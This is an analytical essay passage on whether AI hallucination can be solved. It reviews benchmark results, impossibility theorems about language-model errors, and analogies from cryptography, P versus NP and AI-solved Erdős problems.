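Results on other tests are less encouraging, though the best-known ones are older than Argon. FACTS, a set of tests that Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers answering from memory, searching the web, describing images and sticking to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at about 69%. HalluHard, from early 2026, tests models with follow-up questions in long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and checks whether their citations support their claims. In the original results, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30% by that test's own definition.

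HalluHard resembles ordinary chatbot use more than a quiz does. A model can simply decline a short question, but in a long answer it has to identify each claim it can't support while keeping the rest of the answer useful. Google has greatly reduced one kind of hallucination, but we won't know how much other kinds have declined until someone runs Argon and Carbon on tests like this.

### Did new incentives cause the fall?

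If hallucinations persisted because tests rewarded guessing, they should become rarer once an important test punishes it. Something like that experiment took place in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, which punishes guessing, to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. It also removed three older tests, which VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* says AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis' paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) had made the same argument about incentives.

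The large falls in Google's hallucination rates came afterwards. The reward for lowering them was also large enough to matter. When Argon came out, the index gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Argon's hallucination rate was 39 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which was worth about two points on the index. The two models tied overall, so Argon would have finished about two points behind if it had guessed as freely as Astra without getting more answers right.

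But this is only a correlation, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. Every company faced the same new index, but not all of them responded. OpenAI's rate was 81% for GPT-5 before the change and 86% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and only later fell to 54%. Anthropic's rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 73% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic still cut its wrong answers from 31 to 24 per 100 questions, but by building models that answer nearly twice as many questions correctly. It also already had the lowest rates when the test launched, when no major index rewarded low rates.

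The timing is also tight, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the leaderboard by March, about two months after the index changed. Google might have adjusted the last stages of training in that time, or it might have started earlier because customers complained or Gemini 3 Pro's 88% had led to embarrassing headlines. A statement from Google about why it changed course would be better evidence than the timing.

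The new incentive also has a flaw. Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results on version 1.1 learned the answers to 1% of all the questions, and had previously declined to answer them. Its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 to its index score. But it would make the same number of errors while failing to answer fewer questions correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, which would lower the index score by 0.11. Its index score would therefore fall by 0.01, even though it had learned something and made no new mistakes. That change is too small to affect any company's plans, but it shows why the net score, which would rise by a full point, is the better measure.

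### How the forecasts turned out

Sam Altman's deadline for getting hallucinations to a "much, much better place" fell between December 2024 and June 2025. Near the end of that period, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the previous model on OpenAI's own test. The best models had become better at summarising, and GPT-5-mini, which declines many more questions than o4-mini, came out two months after the deadline. Altman didn't specify how to measure the improvement, so he could claim partial success. His forecast was about a year too early for answering from memory.

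Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, made the clearer forecast in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was wrong, even if "by 2025" meant by the end of that year. In November 2025, all but three of the models that Artificial Analysis tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The questions were deliberately hard, but Artificial Analysis also invited the models to decline them.

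Raza Habib's one-year prediction expired in April 2025, the month o3 and o4-mini were released, so he was wrong about the date. His reasoning, that models already have usable information about which of their answers are likely to be right, has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld about 18 more wrong answers per 100 than Gemini 3 Pro and gave almost as many right ones. It could not have done this without some ability to distinguish what it had learned from guesses.

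The sceptics did better on timing. In an August 2023 essay, Gary Marcus saw no reason to think a solution was imminent, and for at least two years none came. Three years after the essay, the top model on AA-Omniscience still gave 22 wrong answers per 100. Marcus also forecast that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would keep hallucinating if they were just bigger versions of the old model with more data. Both did keep hallucinating, but this forecast is harder to score. OpenAI had also trained them to reason at length before answering, so one can argue that his condition was never met.

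Emily Bender's "This isn't fixable" and Awadallah's "always" had no date, so they can't be scored as forecasts. Whether they look right so far now depends heavily on which of the four meanings of "solved" is used.

If it means no false statements at all, nobody has solved hallucination. Even Argon gives about two wrong answers per 100 hard questions.

If solving hallucination means abstaining when the model does not know, Google has come close on this one test. When Argon lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. The leading models from other companies are still far behind, at 54% for Astra and 69% for Fable 5.1. But a good model should also answer when it does know. To check whether Argon does, someone would have to make it guess on the questions it declined and count how many it got right. A high number would mean that Argon had achieved its low rate by withholding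 answers it knew.

Models now err rarely enough to be acceptable for more uses. About one in 25 of Argon's answers is wrong, compared with one in four for Fable 5.1 and more than half for GPT-5 a year earlier. That is still too many errors for a lawyer who files citations without checking them, but few enough for somebody exploring an unfamiliar subject who will check the important points later. The questions were hard and the models had no search engine, so errors should be rarer in everyday use.

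Artificial Analysis did not give the questions to people, so nobody can yet say whether models make fewer errors than a competent human. A tax lawyer would know few of the answers on medicine or Python, and would get far fewer right than any leading model. But she would probably say when she didn't know, so her hallucination rate might be as low as Argon's.

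## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucinations will stay?

If somebody proved that language models cannot stop hallucinating, we wouldn't need the argument from failed effort, because the proof would explain the past failures and give us reason to expect more, however much companies spent. Several published theorems seem to prove this, but each uses its own definition of hallucination, and none rules out a chatbot that rarely says anything false.

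### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that takes in any string of text and returns another. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output, and they call the function that gives these outputs the ground truth. They define a model as hallucinating if no amount of training makes it match the ground truth on every question. This definition covers much more than plausible falsehoods. For example, a model asked to list all 1,048,576 strings of twenty a's and b's would be hallucinating if it stopped halfway.

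Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all the models, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training, and list all possible questions.
2. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
3. Read down the diagonal, taking the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on.
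4. Define the truth so that it differs from every answer on the diagonal.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for any infinite list of models that a program can generate, and such a list can include all of today's language models.

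A stronger version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. This is always possible because an answer can be any string of text, so there is always one that those models didn't give. The tenth model, for example, is wrong about the tenth question and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

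The proof's weak point is that it defines the correct answers only after the models' answers are fixed. It therefore shows that no model would be right in every possible world, but a chatbot only has to be right about the actual one. In Xu and colleagues' framework, the function f that gives the correct answers is itself computable, so for any particular f, some program gets every answer right. Their theorem shows that no single training procedure will find the right program for every possible f.

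*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) defends the impossibility claim with an example that avoids this objection. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine whether every computer program will stop or run forever on any given input. If a model answered every such question and was wrong about only a finite number of them, we could add a list of corrections and get a program that was always right, which contradicts Turing's proof. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many of these questions, even though the correct answers were not constructed to contradict it. Mohsin and colleagues point out that programmers do ask questions like this, such as whether a loop will end.

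But errors are unavoidable only if the model has to answer every question. It could output "I don't know" for the programs it can't analyse. Mohsin and colleagues reply that refusing would show that the model is incomplete. That is true, but an incomplete model can still avoid making false statements.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala ask how often a model will make things up, which is closer to what users care about. They study "factoids", arbitrary pieces of information such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, and count a false one as a hallucination. Most of their assumptions favour the model, namely that the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and each document contains at most one factoid. They also assume that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones and that the training text gives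 no clue about which unseen factoids are true.

Finally, Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, by which they mean that it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. (More exactly, the pieces that it produces with a given probability occur with that probability on average.) This differs from the usual sense, in which a calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards their kind of calibration.

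A calibrated model must produce new factoids, meaning ones that aren't in its training data, at about the same rate as real text does. We can estimate that rate by counting the factoids that appear only once in the data. Suppose we read 100 birthday notices, and 20 of them are about people who appear in no other notice. If we set aside one notice at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't mention the person in it. So the chance that the next notice will be about somebody new is also roughly 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The model can't distinguish true new factoids from false ones, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so nearly all the new factoids it produces will be hallucinations.

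With at least 99% probability, the bound for n training documents is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny when there is a lot of training text and there are far more possible falsehoods than facts.

The bound gives no reason to expect arithmetic errors, since arithmetic follows rules. It doesn't explain invented references either, because most books and articles are mentioned in many places. Fabricated legal cases and citations, which are among the most notorious hallucinations, therefore need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have the capacity to store all the titles.

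More training text might not lower the bound. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. This supports Gary Marcus's prediction that a bigger version of the same model with more data would keep hallucinating, but only for a model with no training beyond pretraining.

### Twice the misclassification rate

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. Their main theorem compares two tasks, which are producing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. In the judging test, half the examples are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, they accept an answer if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where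 |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid answers. The miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and their total probability in real text.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects a valid answer, the model is giving that answer too little probability. When δ is small, the model gives the rejected answers as a group about the right total probability, so the missing probability must have gone to rejected answers that are wrong.

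Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted answers together, so its training would not be finished.

For arbitrary facts, they derive a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the answer to a question answered nowhere else, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement depends on imagining that somebody picks an unseen person's birthday at random after training has ended, so that no model could know it in advance. We can imagine this because the training data contain nothing about that birthday.

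Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once, so s is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts another 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least 19% wrong. With a million statements and the same s, the third term is about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 8%. The paper's figure of "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large collections. It also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the text mentions them, so someone who asks only about obscure people will see many more errors.

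Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by describing a calibrated model that errs at about this rate. The model has memorized every birthday in its training text. For everyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the text, and otherwise picks a date at random. People mostly write down birthdays they know, so the text contains few admissions of ignorance. The model imitates these writers but lacks their information, so adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not cure the problem.

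### If the model abstains

Now suppose we change this model so that it outputs "I don't know" for every birthday it hasn't seen. It then makes no errors. δ rises to about 20%, because in 20% of cases the real text gives a date and the model abstains. This lowers the theorem's minimum error rate to zero, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

Pretraining alone would not produce this model, because the model gives no probability to birthdays that turn up in new text. But companies train their models further after pretraining, and the theorem doesn't rule out teaching them to abstain this way. Whether companies reward abstention is a separate question about incentives. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that it is inevitable only for base models, which have only been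 pretrained. They also point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after further training.

A model that abstains can still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, so the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread as a claim that honest models must make things up.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the broader claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their example is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that are in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", does sums such as 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never gives a false answer.

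By Xu and colleagues' formal definition, this system hallucinates whenever it abstains on a question that has an answer, because "I don't know" isn't the correct answer. They soften this later in the paper, accepting that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The calculator does answer new questions, but it would be wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

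### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by showing that there is a single truth about which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. But they prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of an error can be made as small as we like.

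Both can hold if, for example, users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards then makes infinitely many errors, but users ask those questions only about one time in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove their result with a program that memorises its training data. It repeats the stored answer to any question in that data and returns an empty string for any other question. As the training data grow, the chance that a user asks something new shrinks towards zero. The proof requires that the data contain no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as in training. The result would not hold for someone who looks for questions that the model gets wrong.

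The program would also need an absurd amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, it would need more than 10^30 examples by their formula. They show that no method can do much better unless we assume something about how language works. They describe this program only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors we see in practice. Computability alone doesn't require frequent errors, so if a chatbot often gets things wrong, the cause must be its data or its training.

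Their definition is also stricter than the usual one, because it can count the empty string as a hallucination. Most people would call it an abstention. If an empty string counts as an abstention, the memorising program never hallucinates, even with very little data, although it would be almost useless.

### Adding a search engine

Mohsin and colleagues accept that looking up documents can reduce hallucination, but deny that it can eliminate hallucination for all questions. Xu and colleagues, who proved the original theorem, are more cautious. They say the theorem is "inapplicable" to a model that gets information about the truth from an outside source, but consider it an open problem whether this approach will work on a large scale.

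I think both positions are defensible. A model with a search engine and a fixed set of documents is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to the whole system for questions that the documents don't cover. But the argument depends on setting the correct answer to a question after the system has responded, which is impossible if the system can look up the correct answer first. Search therefore protects the model on questions that somebody has already answered correctly in writing, if the model finds the right document and reads it properly. Models don't do this reliably yet. On the HalluHard test, the best system with web search still had a hallucination rate of 30%.

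A better model can also escape a limit on an older kind of model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. A trigram model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the last two words. If both sentences are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. This impossibility proof no longer matters, because later models can use the whole sentence. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 kept miscounting the D's in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D.

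The pretraining theorems, by contrast, apply to any system that learns to match the distribution of text, whatever type of neural network it uses. But they don't support Emily Bender's argument that hallucinations come from picking a likely next word. Kalai and colleagues say that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker.

Mohsin and colleagues add that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This is correct, but a model that has run out of room can say so. Limited memory makes ignorance unavoidable, and a further step is needed to get from ignorance to false statements. (Their printed proof that every model errs infinitely often also contains a slip. It uses the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. Xu and colleagues' proof does not have this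 problem.)

### Which meanings of "solved" remain possible?

The theorems rule out less than their titles suggest:

| Result | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A model that answers every question correctly, whatever the truth is | A model that abstains, or is wrong only about questions that people rarely ask |
| Mohsin and colleagues, on programs that may never stop | A model that always answers yes or no and is never wrong | A model that says "I don't know" about the hard cases |
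| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* | A calibrated model that seldom errs on topics full of one-off facts | The same model after further training makes it less calibrated |
| Kalai and colleagues, on pretraining | The same, even if the training text includes "I don't know" | A model that learns to abstain after pretraining, or looks facts up |

If "solved" means that the model makes no false statements, the database with a calculator already qualifies. The theorems show only that no model can answer every question without error. Engineers may still be unable in practice to build a general chatbot that never errs, because its training text and the documents it consults contain mistakes, but the theorems don't prove this.

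If solving hallucination means that a model abstains when it doesn't know, the pretraining theorems show that a calibrated base model will fail on facts that appear only once in its training data. None of the results shows that a model must still fail after further training.

Whether errors can be rare enough for a given use depends on the topic. A base model that gets 19% of birthdays wrong would be no good for a genealogist, but the same model might rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times in its training data. None of the theorems compares models with people. If a computer could in principle carry out human reasoning, the diagonal argument applies to us as well, and it gives no reason to think that a model must make more errors than a competent human.

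*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes Xu and colleagues' theorem to mean that researchers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it. That seems sensible, and the theorem also affects which past failures we should count as evidence. A company that tried to build a model that answers everything correctly was certain to fail, whether or not reliable abstention was achievable. That failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not make anyone more pessimistic about the easier goals.

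## How has the same reasoning fared in mathematics and cryptography?

Cryptographers routinely and openly rely on the argument from failed effort. Modern encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. As Quanta Magazine explains, nobody has proved that such functions exist. People trust a cipher mostly because capable attackers have tried to break it and failed.

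The lecture slides *Modeling the security of cryptography, part 1* apply this reasoning to AES, a standard cipher for scrambling data. An attacker who tests 2^111 keys a year has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of finding the right one in that year. But the attacker may know a quicker method than guessing. The lecturer hopes there isn't one, because dozens of experts have attacked AES in public and their methods seem to have converged. Convergence is better evidence than failure alone, because it means further work has stopped producing much stronger attacks. But this kind of checking doesn't scale well, because users care about many ciphers and each one needs its own experts.

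Counting a cipher's possible keys is no substitute for a serious attempt to break it. O'Reilly's *Computer Security and Cryptography* describes how the mathematician Georg Hamel calculated that the Kryha, a German cipher machine of the 1920s, had 4.57 × 10^50 keys and concluded that only immortals could break it. The American codebreaker William Friedman broke it anyway, and a later book titled its chapter on his work "2 Hours, 41 Minutes". Hamel had shown that trying every key would fail, but nobody had yet seriously tried other methods.

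### Factoring and SIKE

The RSA cipher, published in 1977, uses a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages. Researchers have worked publicly on factoring such numbers ever since. The largest they had factored was 100 digits long in 1991, 155 in 1999, 232 in 2009 and 250 in 2020, compared with 617 digits in a common RSA key.

These partial successes make the failure more informative. Mathematicians found much better factoring methods during those decades, so the search was clearly able to find things. Each advance reduced the computation that factoring required, but the amount remained large, and users had time to switch to longer keys.

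Still, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Mind Matters' *New Clue in the Problem That Haunts All Cryptography?* (2022) quotes Erica Klarreich: "Someone could find a fast way to factor numbers at any moment." In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers, though nobody has yet built one large enough to use it on the necessary scale. The failures to find a fast method for ordinary computers were poor evidence about what a different kind of machine could do.

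Shor's method is why NIST, the American standards agency, held a contest for ciphers that a quantum computer could not break. One entry, SIKE, used a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. It was one of four candidates to reach the fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Other researchers soon extended the attack, and SIKE left the contest.

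The scheme had survived eleven years of scrutiny. Specialists had attacked it throughout the contest, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a scaled-down version. To agree on a shared key, the two parties had to publish extra information about their secrets, which *MCSI* (2026) says "proved fatal". *POKEx* (2026) explains that the attack combined this information with a theorem in pure mathematics by Ernst Kani. Kani had published the theorem in 1997, before the cipher existed, but most of the people who knew it were not trying to break the cipher.

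There were warnings before the 2022 attacks. Christophe Petit had used the extra information to break versions of the scheme with unusual settings. De Quehen, Kutas and colleagues (2020), in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, completely broke a related system when six or more parties used it. They stressed, correctly, that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE itself. CSIDH, a related cipher, does not publish the extra information, and the 2022 attacks did not affect it.

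The time-invariant rule, which considers only a problem's age, gives an eleven-year-old problem an 8% chance of being solved in the next year and a 49-year-old one a 2% chance. An 8% chance justifies a forecast of "probably not next year", and the break of SIKE doesn't refute that forecast. But 8% is far too high a risk for a cipher that has to protect secrets for decades. The progress of the attacks was more informative than the problems' ages. Attacks on factoring improved at a rate that people could measure and plan for, while attacks on SIKE's relatives were getting closer to SIKE itself, whose safety margin nobody could calculate.

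### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, in this technical sense of "quick". Nobody knows whether this is true, but most computer scientists think it isn't.

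The simplest argument for P ≠ NP is an unusually good argument from failed effort. Thousands of problems, from scheduling to packing, are "NP-complete", and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all the rest. People in many fields have looked for such an algorithm since the early 1970s, often for commercial reasons, without finding one.

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P = NP. Lipton (2024) reports in *Guess Which Way?* that 61% thought P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019 (another published figure for 2019 is about 80%). Among those who had thought hard about the problem, the figure was 99%. Each poll drew only 100 to 152 people, all volunteers.

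Ten more years without an algorithm can't explain the rise from 61% to 83%. For that alone to change one person's mind so much, she would have to believe that researchers had a two in three chance of finding a fast algorithm during the decade if one existed. More likely, different people answered, or other results persuaded them. The respondents were also worse at predicting dates than their confidence might suggest. In the first poll (Gasarch 2002), 17 of the 79 people who gave a date wrongly expected an answer before 2020.

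People have spent just as long failing to prove that P ≠ NP, which should count as evidence against it. But the two failures cancel out only if the searches had equal power, meaning the same chance of finding what they were looking for if it existed. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that P ≠ NP, and researchers had a 50% chance of finding a fast algorithm if there is one and a 50% chance of finding a proof if there isn't. Failing at both leaves us at 50%. If the chance of finding a proof was only 5%, failing at both raises the probability of P ≠ NP to 66%. The search for a proof probably did have low power, since theorists have shown that several broad families of proof techniques cannot settle the question. The search for an algorithm may have had low power too. An algorithm whose running time grows as the thousandth power of the problem's size would make P = NP, but no engineer would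 have noticed it.

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says the main evidence is that the known easy problems and the known NP-complete ones repeatedly come very close to each other but never overlap, as if an "invisible electric fence" kept them apart. He also mentions the half century of failure, but says it isn't the main point.

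Aaronson's example is Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all n items. A simple, fast method, which always takes the set with the most items still missing, never uses more than about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Other researchers proved that a fast method guaranteed to do better than this by any fixed percentage would make P = NP. Aaronson says that algorithms have come this close to proving P = NP again and again without doing so.

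A doubter can reply that these near misses are not independent. Crossing the border anywhere would prove P = NP, so if the algorithm that does it is very hard to find, we would expect to see no crossings at all. But the near misses still suggest that the search could have found an easy way across if there were one. Many of the people who worked along this border were trying to solve a particular problem rather than settle P versus NP, and they had a great many chances to stumble on such a crossing.

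*Could We Have Felt Evidence for SDP ≠ P* (2014) asks whether someone before 1979 could have made an argument like Aaronson's that semidefinite programs were out of reach. That year, Leonid Khachiyan found a fast algorithm for linear programming, and his ideas turned out to extend to semidefinite programs, a much larger class of problems. The question is fair but hypothetical, and we would need an actual list of near misses from before 1979 to show that the argument would have misled people. SIKE is a clearer warning because in 2020 the attacks worked on its relatives but not on SIKE itself, which could also have looked like evidence of a real barrier.

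### A consensus that may have fallen

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Faster methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, and the hypothesis is that no method can bring that number as close to 1 as we like. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the hypothesis dates from 1999 and that most experts believed it. Hundreds of papers use it to argue that other problems are hard.

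On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* says that the model found the proof on 16 October and checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis, are examining the work with Ryan Williams of MIT, and all three have warned that their involvement does not certify the proof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), dated 7 November, reports a second disproof, from Anthropic, and no expert verdict on either.

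Even if the result holds, P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm is much slower than any fixed power of n. It is also useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version only tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He confirmed that the Lean version states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound, but did not judge whether the proof is correct.

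If the proof survives, the argument from failed effort will have failed strikingly, and Szeider's figure helps explain why. People who wrote programs for 3-SAT could never have discovered this algorithm by noticing that a program ran surprisingly fast. Their failure was strong evidence against useful methods, but very weak evidence against methods that are faster only on absurdly large inputs. Believers in P ≠ NP should probably become slightly less confident, since much of their evidence also comes from failed effort.

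### How long do conjectures stay open?

One way to check such forecasts is to collect many conjectures and see how long each one stayed open. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, recalls that *New Scientist* tried this about nine years earlier. The magazine used a small set of solved conjectures and gave P versus NP about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. Using only solved conjectures makes the typical wait look too short, because it leaves out those that are still open.

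*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, avoids this mistake. The group listed the conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded the dates of each one's proposal and any resolution, and updated the list in 2020. It then applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. For each age, the method calculates the share of conjectures open at that age that were still open at the next, then multiplies these shares together. An unsolved conjecture counts as open up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

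The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which means a 0.7% chance of a solution in any one year and 2% in any three. For the fourteen years from 2010 to 2024 it gives 9%, compared with *New Scientist*'s 50%. An exponential curve also means that a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one open for ten. This is surprising, because easy conjectures should be solved first, leaving the hard ones. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have offset this.

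AI Impacts warns that the figures are probably biased. Conjectures proved within a month seldom become famous as conjectures, so Wikipedia's list leaves out many quick successes. Other conjectures are on the list because a celebrated proof made them famous. The 100-year figure therefore describes problems that people remember, and it comes from a time when only humans were looking for proofs.

### Sixty-eight open problems

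The results of 2026 severely tested that half-life. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August. He chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and most had already received a great deal of attention. Naming them in advance prevents anyone from counting only the successes.

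The research group Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if it came with a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. These are all its successes across both rounds:

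| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Companies' figures can be far lower because they leave out failed attempts. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the ten results it announced in August cost roughly $2,000 in computing, or $200 each. Epoch's models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can cost more than finding the argument.

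Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The first n powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős thought that the largest member of such a set could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that it can fall below any such fraction. Any attempt to prove Erdős right was therefore certain to fail, even if proving him wrong was easy. The answer to problem 74 was also the opposite of what Erdős and his collaborators had suspected.

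Astra's failures were a poor guide to what would happen next. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. So at least twelve problems that Astra had failed to solve were solved within about two months of Epoch's announcement. The 172 attempts were close to one attempt repeated many times, and they showed what Astra could do at that price.

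With a half-life of 100 years, we would have expected about 0.1 solutions among 68 conjectures in three months. There were 17, about 140 times as many. Using the base rate meant assuming that future efforts would be roughly the same kind as past ones, which turned out to be false. Even so, three-quarters of the conjectures were still open, and a bet made in August against a particular one being solved by the end of October would probably have won.

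### The October manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions come from a collection that OpenAI published on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the papers claim progress on 372 problems. Some results are only partial. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14.

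By 29 November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, which experts will need a long time to read. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

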